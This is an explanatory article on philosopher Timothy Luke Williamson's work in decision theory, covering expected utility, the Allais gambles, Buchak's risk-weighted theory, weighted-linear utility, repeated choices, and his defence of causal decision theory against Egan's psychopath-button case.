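# Timothy Luke Williamson on risk aversion, fanaticism and decision theory

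## Who Williamson is, and the standard theory of risky choice

Timothy Luke Williamson is a philosopher at Columbia University who works on decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when the results are uncertain. He and Christopher Bottomley have defended a theory that allows a rational person to dislike risk in ways that the standard account, expected utility theory, forbids. He has also defended causal decision theory, the view that options should be judged by what they would cause. He is a different person from the logician Timothy Williamson, who held the Wykeham chair at Oxford from 2000 to 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Timothy Williamson* page.

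### Career and works

Williamson received his doctorate from the Australian National University in 2021 with a thesis called *Dominance in Decision Theory*. *Tim Williamson and the pursuit of Rationalism at Oxford*, a profile by his old school, TAS, says the thesis has six chapters and 80,000 words, much of it about risk. It also says he was due to take up a four-year fellowship at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. The institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its final list of publications includes nothing by Williamson but many papers by Hayden Wilkinson, another philosopher of risk with a similar name. Williamson is now an assistant professor, and his Columbia profile, *Timothy Luke Williamson*, also lists free will, religious commitment and the nature of objective value among his interests.

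The thesis concerns principles of dominance. The simplest, State-wise Dominance, holds that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Williamson concludes that most dominance principles have exceptions but remain useful within limits. Limits are needed because a choice can affect how likely each state is. For example, a cyclist might reason that it is best to leave a bicycle unlocked, since that is less bother whether or not the bicycle is stolen, but this ignores the effect of the lock on the chance of theft. Decision theorists usually respond by restricting the principle to states that do not depend on the choice, though they disagree about what kind of dependence matters.

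Some philosophers think it can be rational to have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Williamson uses State-wise Dominance to challenge this view in "A risky challenge for intransitive preferences", a paper for the journal *Noûs*. In a lottery with three equally likely tickets, ticket 1 at first wins A, ticket 2 wins B and ticket 3 wins C. The tickets are then relabelled so that ticket 1 wins B, ticket 2 wins C and ticket 3 wins A. Every ticket now wins something that a person with these preferences likes less, yet each prize still has a one-in-three chance. By State-wise Dominance, the person should pay a small sum to have the old labels back. According to the abstract, in PhilArchive's *Results for 'intransitive preferences'*, defenders of intransitivity must give up the rationality of such preferences, deny State-wise Dominance, or accept that reason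 can require people to pay for relabelling the tickets of a fair lottery.

In *Rational risk‐aversion*, the paper that matters most here, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) argue that expected utility theory rules out a range of reasonable preferences, and that the best-known alternatives, including Lara Buchak's, violate a plausible axiom called Betweenness. They propose a formula called weighted-linear utility, in which each outcome has a weight as well as a utility and a probability. They also want a theory that lets a person treat risk differently when the stakes are small than when they are enormous.

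Williamson's other papers mostly concern causal decision theory. One answers a counterexample involving a button that kills all psychopaths. Two more, written with Alexander Sandgren, deal with determinism. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, start from the problem that the theory, as it stands, tells people to deny Newtonian physics however confident they are that it is true. They blame the standard way of assessing claims about what would have happened had someone acted otherwise. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson propose that rational agents give no weight in deliberation to outcomes they believe would involve a broken law of nature. Solomon replies in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, granting that the proposal handles the counterexamples but doubting that it always gives the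 answer causal decision theorists want in Newcomb's Problem, the puzzle that gave rise to their theory.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be, about which the agent may be unsure, and an act together with a state settles the outcome. The agent has a credence in each state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act A, where the states are S₁ to Sₙ, is

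EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(A, S₁) + p(S₂)·u(A, S₂) + … + p(Sₙ)·u(A, Sₙ),

where p(S) is the credence in a state and u(A, S) the utility of doing A in that state. Expected utility theory ranks acts by this sum. A farmer who thinks hail has a 20% chance of destroying an uninsured crop might give utility 100 to a good uninsured harvest, 0 to a ruined one, and 90 to being insured, whatever the weather. Going without insurance has expected utility 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the farmer should insure.

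John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, derived utilities from preferences between lotteries. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then find the lottery between A and C that the person considers as good as B. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of A, then u(B) = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

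Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms ranks lotteries as if by expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, must have transitive preferences, and must have no preference so overriding that small enough changes in probability could never offset it. The remaining axiom, Independence, is the contested one. Take any gambles X, Y and Z and any probability p greater than 0. Under Independence, a person prefers X to Y exactly when they prefer

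a p chance of X and a 1 − p chance of Z

to

a p chance of Y and a 1 − p chance of Z.

The thought behind it is that if Z comes up, the person gets Z whichever option they took, so the choice makes a difference only if they get X or Y.

A much less controversial principle is that one should prefer a gamble that first-order stochastically dominates the alternative. One gamble dominates another in this sense if its chance of reaching any given level of value is at least as high, and for some level is higher. Consider a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and another that pays $11 if it lands tails. The first pays more on heads and the second pays more on tails, so neither is better in every state. But both give a 50% chance of at least $10, and only the second gives any chance of $11, so the second dominates for anyone who prefers more money. Expected utility theory always favours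 the dominating gamble. One can accept that verdict without accepting Independence, as most critics of the theory do.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

A person is risk averse about money, in the economists' sense, if they prefer any sum for certain to a gamble with the same average payout. For example, they would take $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Expected utility theory accounts for this preference by attributing to them a concave utility function, a curve that flattens as it rises because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. If the utility of a sum is its square root, $50 has a utility of about 7.07, while the coin toss has an expected utility of 5, half the utility of $100. Since $25 also has a utility of 5, this person would swap the toss for any larger sum.

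The dispute is about aversion to risk in utility itself. Suppose the prizes are measured by how good they are for the agent, so that the declining value of money is already taken into account. A sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 then have the same expected utility, and the theory requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The disputed question is whether a rational person may still prefer the sure 5.

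*What is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2016) uses a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson to separate the two attitudes. A professional gambler owns one copy of a favourite book and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he is risk averse. The gambler replies that years in the trade have left him indifferent to risk, and that a second and third copy would be of almost no use to him. Somebody else might refuse the same bet because they dislike gambling. The standard treatment gives both people the same concave curve, even though their reasons differ.

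Defenders of the orthodox view answer that expected utility theory is meant to represent a pattern of preference mathematically, not to describe how people think, so any utility curve that reproduces the pattern will do. Stefánsson and Bradley object that people also use the theory to explain choices and to advise on policy. An adviser who recommends an option because of its utilities needs those utilities to exist before the choice.

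But the critics face a deeper difficulty, because if preferences between lotteries define utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern held, then aversion to risk in utility is impossible by definition. A person who hates gambling might demand a 99% chance of A before giving up B. The method would then assign B a utility of 0.99, even if the person thought B far worse than A, because it counts their dislike of the gamble as part of B's utility. Stefánsson and Bradley accept that the complaint has no clear meaning without another way to measure utility, but they reply that other ways exist. Theirs starts from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which does not assume that the value of a lottery is a probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.

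### The Allais gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais found a case that does not depend on how anyone measures utility. It involves a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which is drawn at random. A person faces two separate choices, one between gambles A and B and the other between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
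| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A gives $1 million for sure. B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and D gives a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer A to B and D to C.

No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Let nothing have utility 0. Preferring A to B requires

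u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m), which simplifies to 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m).

Preferring D to C requires 0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m), the reverse of what preferring A to B requires. A utility curve for money that flattens steeply does not make the two preferences consistent, because the theory recommends A and C if $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much as $1 million, and B and D if it is worth more.

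The table shows the clash with Independence. In the first two columns of prizes, which cover tickets 1 to 11, A matches C and B matches D. Let X be the sure $1 million, and let Y be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Then A gives an 11% chance of X, B gives an 11% chance of Y, and both give $1 million the other 89% of the time. C and D differ from A and B only in giving nothing the other 89% of the time. Under Independence, changing what tickets 12 to 100 pay by the same amount for both options should not reverse anyone's preference.

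Yet the preferences are hard to dismiss as a mistake. Choosing B means accepting a 1% chance of winning nothing when a fortune was guaranteed. With C and D the person will probably win nothing anyway, and a 90% chance of that is only slightly worse than 89%. As Stefánsson and Bradley describe the common attitude, cutting the risk of winning nothing from 1% to zero matters more than cutting it by one percentage point when it is already high. Expected utility theory requires the two cuts to have the same value. The fact that people often choose this way could, taken alone, reflect a widespread mistake. But many people stand by their choices after seeing the arithmetic, and that troubles philosophers.

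### What defenders of expected utility can say

Not everyone stands by the Allais preferences. Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility theory to subjective credences, admitted to them at first, but changed his mind about the second pair of gambles after setting both pairs out ticket by ticket. In each pair, the choice makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, the second pair offers the same prizes as the first. This is a good argument, but it assumes that a person should assess each ticket's prize separately, which somebody who cares about the overall spread of a gamble will deny.

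Another defence spreads the choice over time. Suppose the organisers first reveal whether the winning ticket is among 12 to 100. If it is, the player collects a fixed prize and the game ends. If not, the player picks between the sure million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. The player's possible plans amount to A and B if the fixed prize is $1 million, and to C and D if it is nothing. A player with the Allais preferences plans to take the sure million in the first game and the gamble in the second. But when the later choice comes, the player faces the same two options in both games. If only what can still happen matters, the player will want the same thing both times, and so will abandon one of the plans. The critic has to say either that a rational person can stick to a plan against their later preference, or that prizes no longer available still bear on the choice. Neither reply is absurd,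 but each makes the critic's position harder to accept.

The most flexible defence is to redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing in a long shot, because of the regret. If so, the "nothing" in gamble B is a different outcome from the "nothing" in D, and the contradiction disappears. Suppose $1 million has utility 1, $5 million has 1.2, and ordinary nothing has 0. D then beats C by 0.12 to 0.11. If the regretful nothing has utility −d, gamble B is worth 1.01 − 0.01d, which is less than A's value of 1 when d exceeds 1. The regret therefore has to lower utility by more than the difference between $1 million and ordinary nothing. If $5 million had utility 1.5, d would have to exceed 4.

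This seems the right account of the choice for people who really would feel such regret, and they were never a counterexample to the theory. But if outcomes can be described as finely as we like, any preferences can be made to fit expected utility theory, which then rules nothing out. John Broome, a philosopher sympathetic to the theory, proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That brings the argument back to which preferences are rational. There is also a technical problem, because the axioms require preferences between all mixtures of outcomes, and it is unclear what it would be to receive for certain "nothing, after turning down a certain million".

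Some people say that they expect no regret and just dislike how gamble B spreads its chances over the prizes. Stefánsson and Bradley would count this as a desire about the chances themselves and include it in the agent's utilities. Williamson and Bottomley instead leave the prizes as they are and change the formula for valuing gambles.

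## Three theories of rational risk aversion

Lara Buchak had already changed the formula in another way in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), where she argued that a rational person may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread, as well as their average. Williamson and Bottomley think her theory allows too much in one respect and too little in another.

### Buchak's formula

There is a second way to work out an expected utility. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps these steps but replaces each chance with a function of it, r. Let the utilities of the outcomes, from worst to best, be u₁ to uₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of doing at least as well as uⱼ. Then

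REU = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and rises with the probability. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a risk-averse person has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), on what attitudes to risk AI agents should have, applies this function to a bet with an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100. The bet's expected utility is 50, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so this person turns it down.

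Buchak's best argument is that means-ends reasoning, even with a person's utilities and credences fixed, does not settle how far to give up a chance of something excellent for a better guaranteed minimum. Two people saving for retirement could share all their desires and beliefs, yet one might prioritise being sure of a modest pension while the other prioritises a good chance of a large one. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) describes Buchak's view that means-ends reasoning requires any improvement in a possible outcome to make a gamble better, but the gain need not be proportional to the outcome's probability. Since r always increases with probability, her theory never favours a stochastically dominated gamble.

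It also permits the Allais preferences. Let the utility of a sum of money be its square root, so that $1 million has utility 1,000 and $5 million about 2,236, and let r(p) = p². The four gambles are then worth

- A: 1,000
- B: 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,236 = 992.5
- C: 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1
- D: 0.10² × 2,236 = 22.4.

This person prefers A to B and D to C. Cutting the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% lowers r by almost 0.02, but cutting it from 11% to 10% lowers r by about 0.002.

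Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have argued that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Briggs adds that Buchak's agents lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects both arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Unlike these arguments, Williamson and Bottomley's complaint does not depend on Independence.

### Betweenness and the three boxes

Keep the same person and consider a coin toss that pays $1 or $25. Its value is 1 + 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 2, and $4 for certain also has utility 2, so the person is indifferent between them. Now suppose a second coin decides which of the two they get. That gives a 25% chance of $1, a 50% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $25, with value

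1 + 0.75² × (2 − 1) + 0.25² × (5 − 2) = 1.75.

The person is indifferent between two options but dislikes tossing a coin to decide between them. This violates Betweenness, which Williamson and Bottomley defend as a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked.

An example with three boxes shows its appeal. The first box contains a ticket for the toss between $1 and $25, and the second contains $4. The third contains a copy of one or the other, chosen by a coin toss that nobody saw. Whichever it contains, the person considers it exactly as good as what is in each of the first two boxes. Yet they would choose $3.07 for certain over the third box, even though they would prefer either of its possible contents to $3.07.

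Buchak's defenders can reply that the overall shape of a gamble matters, and that the third box differs in shape from the other two. Compared with the first box, it halves the chance of ending up with $1, which adds 0.3125 to the value, but halves the chance of $25, which takes away 0.5625. They can say that a person who cares about shape need not value all three gambles equally just because they value two of them equally. The argument from the boxes also goes through the possibilities one at a time, much as Savage did when he defended Independence. Someone who rejects that reasoning about the Allais gambles might reject it here too.

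In the Allais gambles, though, whether one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up can decide whether the person goes home with a fortune or with nothing, while the coin that fills the third box decides only between two things the person values equally. This difference seems a good reason to keep Betweenness after giving up Independence. But it will not persuade someone who thinks that only the final sums of money matter, because the coin changes the chances of those sums.

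Doody, in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, makes a similar case against Buchak. One bet on a horse race gives a 25% chance of 4 units of utility and otherwise 2, and another gives a 75% chance of 3 and otherwise 1. With r(p) = p², each bet is worth 2.125, but a coin toss between them is worth only 2.03125. All three gambles have an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.75. None can be turned into another by a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outwards while keeping the average fixed. Buchak defines risk aversion as a dislike of such spreads, so it is hard to say what extra risk the coin toss adds.

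Because a person could just take one of the bets without using the coin, Doody imagines someone who values money in proportion to its amount and must choose between two doors. The first door has both bets and a sure $2.125 behind it, and she may take one of the three. The second has $2.0625. If she thinks she is equally likely to pick any of the three prizes, Buchak's formula values the first door at 2, so she should open the second, even though she prefers every prize behind the first to the $2.0625. She could avoid this by choosing a prize in advance and sticking to it. Doody allows that Buchak's theory may survive such cases, but with drawbacks.

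### Weighted-linear utility

The formula that Williamson and Bottomley defend respects Betweenness and still permits the Allais preferences. With p, u and w for the probability, utility and weight of each outcome, and every weight positive, the value of a gamble is

WLU = (p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ).

The economist Soo Hong Chew introduced the theory, and economists still cite Chew's 1983 paper for it, as *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) does. Williamson and Bottomley add an account of why a rational person might follow it.

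If every weight is the same, the weights cancel and a gamble's value is its expected utility. If better outcomes have smaller weights, the gamble is worth less than its expected utility. Its value minus its expected utility equals the covariance of weight and utility divided by the average weight, and the covariance is negative in this case.

Betweenness follows from the form of the fraction. If two gambles both have value v, each gamble's numerator is v times its denominator. A lottery over the two averages their numerators and their denominators using the same weights. Its numerator is therefore also v times its denominator, so its value is v.

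For the Allais gambles, keep the square-root utilities and let the weight of a sum of money be 1 divided by (1 + its fourth root). Winning nothing then has weight 1, $1 million has weight 0.0307 and $5 million has weight 0.0207. The value of gamble B is

(0.89 × 0.0307 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.0207 × 2,236) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.0307 + 0.10 × 0.0207),

or about 810.9. The three theories value the gambles as follows.

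| Gamble | Expected utility | Buchak, with r(p) = p² | Weighted-linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,113.6 | 992.5 | 810.9 |
| C | 110 | 12.1 | 3.77 |
| D | 223.6 | 22.4 | 5.13 |

The 1% chance of nothing makes up a quarter of B's denominator, which is why B does so badly. In C and D, most of the probability is on nothing, so their denominators are almost equal (0.893 and 0.902). D ranks higher because its numerator is larger (4.63 against 3.37).

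The argument about plans made in advance also applies to weighted-linear utility. Once the player knows that one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up, the sure million has a value of 1,000 and the 10/11 chance of $5 million only about 384, so the player will take the million even after planning to gamble. Defenders of the theory need the same replies as other critics of Independence.

They also have to restrict the weights, because if weights fall too fast as utility rises, a better prize can make a gamble worse. Suppose the weight of an outcome with utility u is 1/(1 + u²). A gamble with a 1% chance of utility 1 and a 99% chance of 0 is then worth about 0.005. Raising the prize to utility 10 lowers the gamble's value to about 0.001, which violates stochastic dominance. The fourth-root weights avoid this.

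Falling weights do not even guarantee a dislike of every mean-preserving spread. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 5 and each utility u has weight 100 − u². A 99% chance of 5 and a 1% chance of 1 is then worth 4.9474. Replacing the 1 with an even chance of 0 or 2 raises the value to 4.9476, although it only adds risk. The fourth-root weights avoid this too, but anyone who thinks rational people dislike all such spreads needs a stronger condition than falling weights.

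### What the weights mean

The weights can look like distortions of probability. Multiplying each probability by its weight, then dividing by the sum of these products, gives numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do. In gamble B, the 1% chance of nothing becomes about 25%. On this reading, a person who prefers A is a pessimist who exaggerates the chance of losing, which seems like a mistake.

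But this reading fits badly with what the person believes. Ticket 1 has a 1% share of the weight in gamble A, where every ticket wins the same prize, and a 25% share in gamble B. Considering B instead of A doesn't make anyone more confident that ticket 1 will be drawn. Williamson and Bottomley instead interpret an outcome's weight as its significance, meaning how much securing or avoiding it matters when valuing a gamble. The person knows that the chance of winning nothing is 1%, and gives that possibility more importance than its probability alone would give it.

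Buchak's theory also lets bad outcomes count for more, but it makes an outcome's importance depend on its rank among the other possible outcomes. If $4 is the best outcome of one gamble and the worst of another, its weight under r differs between the two. Weighted-linear utility gives $4 the same weight in every gamble, which suits someone who, say, especially wants to avoid destitution and does not much care where it ranks among the possible outcomes.

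Preferences between gambles cannot by themselves show what a person's weights are. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, with utilities of 0 or more and equal weights. The same person can be described by replacing each utility u with u/(1 + u) and giving each outcome the weight 1 + u. The weighted-linear value of any gamble is then EU/(1 + EU), where EU is its original expected utility. This value rises whenever EU rises, so the ranking of gambles is unchanged. Saying that a person gives some outcomes more significance than others therefore requires some other way to tell how good the outcomes are for them. Stefánsson and Bradley made much the same point about aversion to risk in utility.

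All three formulas give every gamble a single number, so they cannot represent a person who neither prefers one of two gambles nor considers them equally good. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman asks whether rationality requires preferences to be complete in this way. His character Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons, and he develops a theory of choice for people like her. If rational preferences can be incomplete, weighted-linear utility and its two rivals all need revising.

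### When the stakes change

If the payoffs in the first Allais choice are in single dollars instead of millions, the person can have $1 for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1, a 10% chance of $5 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people who would choose the certain $1 million in the original version would take this gamble.

With square-root utilities, every utility is now a thousandth of what it was. Expected utility theory ranks the gamble higher at both levels, by 1.11 to 1 in the dollar version. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² ranks the sure thing higher at both levels, by 1 to 0.9925. Easwaran shows that Buchak's ranking cannot change, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number multiplies each gamble's risk-weighted value by that number, which leaves the order of any two gambles the same.

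Under weighted-linear utility, by contrast, the person takes the gamble. The weight of $1 is 0.5 and that of $5 is about 0.40, which makes the gamble worth 1.08. Winning nothing has only twice the weight of winning $1 here, whereas in the millions version it has over 30 times the weight of winning $1 million.

Multiplying utilities can matter, even though the unit of utility is arbitrary, when it involves changing the outcomes themselves. A change of unit keeps the outcomes the same. Writing the utility of $1 million as 1 instead of 1,000 leaves its weight at 0.0307, and all the values shrink together, so their order doesn't change. Replacing $1 million with $1 puts a different outcome in the gamble, and that outcome has its own weight.

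A critic could object that this stakes-sensitivity involves double counting, because the utilities already reflect how much more a million dollars matters than one dollar, and the weights count that importance again. Williamson and Bottomley need to hold that how much it matters to secure an outcome does not depend only on how good the outcome is. Their theory does not require anyone to be stakes-sensitive, since people with equal weights never are, and it seems hard to show that everybody else is irrational.

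Stakes-sensitivity also separates their theory from others that respect Betweenness. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) describes Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion as a leading member of that family. Gul's theory gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's own value. Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million 1.2, and let disappointing outcomes count three times as much as the rest. Gamble B is then worth 0.990, less than A, while D is worth 0.043 and C only 0.040. So Gul's theory permits the Allais preferences without violating Betweenness. But it isn't stakes-sensitive, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the same outcomes disappointing and so never changes its rankings. A person who wants Betweenness but sees no need for stakes-sensitivity so far has no reason to prefer weighted-linear utility to Gul's theory.

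### Repeated choices

Johanna Thoma and Michael Zhao have argued that theories of risk aversion make little difference in practice, because people face many risky choices over a lifetime. Wilkinson illustrates the argument in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* with a $50 donation that could either cure one person of blindness for certain or give a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If utility is proportional to the number cured and r(p) = p², Buchak's formula values the first option at 1 and the second at about 0.01. Over enough independent donations, though, the risky option will almost certainly average close to 1.01 cures per donation. A risk-averse person should then prefer a lifetime of risky donations to a lifetime of safe ones. If each choice should follow the best overall plan, a principle known as resolute choice, they should choose the risky option every time, as someone indifferent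 to risk would.

Wilkinson proves that, for any continuous risk function, the option with the higher average eventually wins in this way. He mistakenly says that 11 repetitions are enough in the example. In fact, 11 risky donations have a risk-weighted value of about 1.1, compared with 11 for the safe ones. The risky plan comes out ahead only after about 320,000 repetitions, so his conclusion that risk aversion survives is stronger than he realised.

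He does not discuss weighted-linear utility, but the same calculation is possible for it. With weights of 1/(1 + √u), which are the fourth-root weights written in terms of utility, the risky plan overtakes the safe one after roughly 5,000 donations. Buchak's deduction for risk grows with the square root of the number of donations, whereas the weighted-linear deduction levels off at about 50 cures, so a surplus of one cure per hundred donations makes up for it much sooner. On these numbers, the long-run argument is stronger against Williamson and Bottomley's theory than against Buchak's.

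The argument would be blocked altogether if the weight shrank by a constant factor with each extra unit of utility. The value of n independent repetitions of a gamble would then be exactly n times the value of one, so repetition would never change whether the person accepts it. But such weights violate stochastic dominance once the stakes are large enough, so Williamson and Bottomley should not want this defence.

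Stochastic dominance has another role in the long-run debate. Wilkinson notes that if a person's other prospects are uncertain enough, combining them with the option that has the higher average can produce a gamble that stochastically dominates the alternative. Any theory that respects dominance, including weighted-linear utility with suitable weights, must then agree with expected utility. But this requires background uncertainty with no worst case. If there is a worst possible background result, the worst total with the risky donation is one cure lower than with the safe one, so the risky donation cannot dominate.

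The long-run argument also fails to rule out risk aversion in some choices. A risk-averse person with Buchak's preferences will always prefer a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, however often the choice recurs, because the two options have the same average. Weighted-linear utility with falling weights gives the same result. Someone who rejects resolute choice can also treat the last few decisions of a life differently from the earlier ones. A person may also face a very large decision only once. One of Wilkinson's examples is a political leader deciding whether to start a war, for whom a lifetime of small gambles does little to average out the risk.

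## Causal decision theory and the psychopath button

The formulas for valuing gambles take the probabilities as given. But sometimes a choice is itself evidence about the state of the world, and the formulas could then use either the person's present credence in a state or their credence in it on the supposition that they make the choice. Causal decision theory uses the first for whatever the choice cannot affect, while evidential decision theory uses the second. Williamson has defended causal decision theory against its best-known recent counterexample, although he moved towards evidential decision theory in his doctoral thesis.

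### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that separates the two theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

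Evidential theory values an act A, where the states are S₁ to Sₙ, at

V(A) = p(S₁ | A)·u(A, S₁) + … + p(Sₙ | A)·u(A, Sₙ),

where p(S | A) is the credence in S on the supposition that the person does A. If utility is proportional to money, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000, so the person should take one.

Causal theory uses p(S) instead, and counts as states only things the agent cannot affect. Let q be the person's credence that the million is in the box. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the person should take both, whatever q is.

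People who take one box usually leave much richer, and evidential theorists think this is a good reason to take one box. Causal theorists reply that the predictor offered those people better boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always want the chooser to take both.

### Egan's counterexample

In "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007), the philosopher Andy Egan describes Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly confident that he isn't one, but he also thinks that only a psychopath would press such a button. The utilities might be as follows:

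| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −30 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button does not turn anyone into a psychopath, so causal decision theory uses Paul's present credence that he is one. If that credence is c, pressing is worth −30c + 10(1 − c) = 10 − 40c, which is positive whenever c is below 1/4. With c = 0.1, pressing is worth 6. But if Paul's credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.8 if he pressed, evidential decision theory values pressing at −22.

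Many people think it would be crazy for Paul to press the button. Egan supports this judgement with an argument that should worry causal theorists, because he agrees with them that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Taking only the opaque box seems wrong because the person who does it confidently expects it to turn out worse than taking both. But if Paul presses the button, he will confidently expect that he has done worse than if he had left it alone, since he will think he has probably killed himself. He can foresee this before he acts. The reason for taking both boxes therefore seems also to be a reason not to press, and causal theory seems to misstate the idea that made it attractive.

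One reply is that Paul's credence in being a psychopath should change as he deliberates. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, thinks the case involves an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. Suppose Paul's credence in being a psychopath would be 0.8 if he pressed and 0.05 if he didn't. If he thinks he will press with probability q, his overall credence is 0.05 + 0.75q, which reaches 1/4 when q is about 0.27. Below that point pressing looks better, so he leans towards it, and above it he leans away. Deliberation leaves him undecided, with both options worth 0. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, has argued that a person like Paul should not act until he reaches such a point. Causal theory then no longer requires Paul to press, but it still allows him to, and Egan's supporters think pressing is wrong.

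### Williamson's replies

Williamson denies that the button is a counterexample in "Causal decision theory is safe from psychopaths" (*Erkenntnis*, 2021). He objects that Egan's premise about what Paul "expects" assumes evidential reasoning. With c = 0.1, Paul is 90% confident that pressing would rid the world of psychopaths and leave him alive. Paul becomes 80% confident of his own death only by supposing that he presses and treating this as evidence about himself. Causal theorists think this is the wrong way to assess an option, for the same reason it is the wrong way to assess taking one box.

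Egan's supporters could answer that a rational person should not do something they would consider a mistake as soon as they had done it. Taking both boxes passes this test, but pressing the button and leaving it alone both fail. If Paul decides not to press, his credence in being a psychopath falls to 0.05, which makes pressing worth 8, and he will think he should have pressed. The mistakes differ in size, since he would judge pressing to be worse than the alternative by 22 and not pressing to be worse by only 8. A rule of choosing the smaller foreseeable mistake would favour not pressing, but it would be a new theory of choice and would need its own defence.

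Readers may still judge that Paul should not press even without this argument, so Williamson gives reasons to distrust that judgement, including dread and the framing of the story. Dread could matter because readers are supposed to treat death as only three times as bad as the removal of all psychopaths is good, which is hard to do. If dying had a utility of −1,000, pressing would be rational under causal theory only if Paul's credence in being a psychopath were below about 1%. Readers who cannot help seeing death as that bad may be giving the right answer to a different problem.

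Williamson also suggests that people confuse correlation with cause. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found evidence of something like this in 1992, when they had students play prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Only 3% cooperated when told that the other player had defected, and 16% when told that the other player had cooperated. But 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice. The first two figures add up to 19%, so at least 18% must have cooperated when they didn't know the choice but would have defected if told it, whichever it was. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their own choice could influence one that somebody else has already made.

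These results make Williamson's diagnosis possible, but they come from a different problem. They show that people can make this mistake about correlated choices, but Egan's readers may instead think that evidence about oneself is a good reason not to act. Dread cannot fully explain their judgement either, because people make similar judgements in cases that involve only small sums of money.

Williamson also argues from a case with two buttons. An example with illustrative numbers shows how a second button can create a problem for Egan. Suppose the red button is the one in Egan's story. The blue button does the same thing, but its payoffs are one unit of utility lower, at −31 and 9. Psychopaths hardly ever like the blue button, so Paul's credence in being one would be just 0.01 if he pressed it.

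Red is better than blue by one unit whether or not Paul is a psychopath, so anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should prefer red to blue. Blue also seems better than pressing nothing, since it is worth 5 on causal theory, with c = 0.1, and 8.6 on evidential theory. If Paul prefers red to blue and blue to nothing, he should prefer red to nothing, which is the choice Egan considers irrational.

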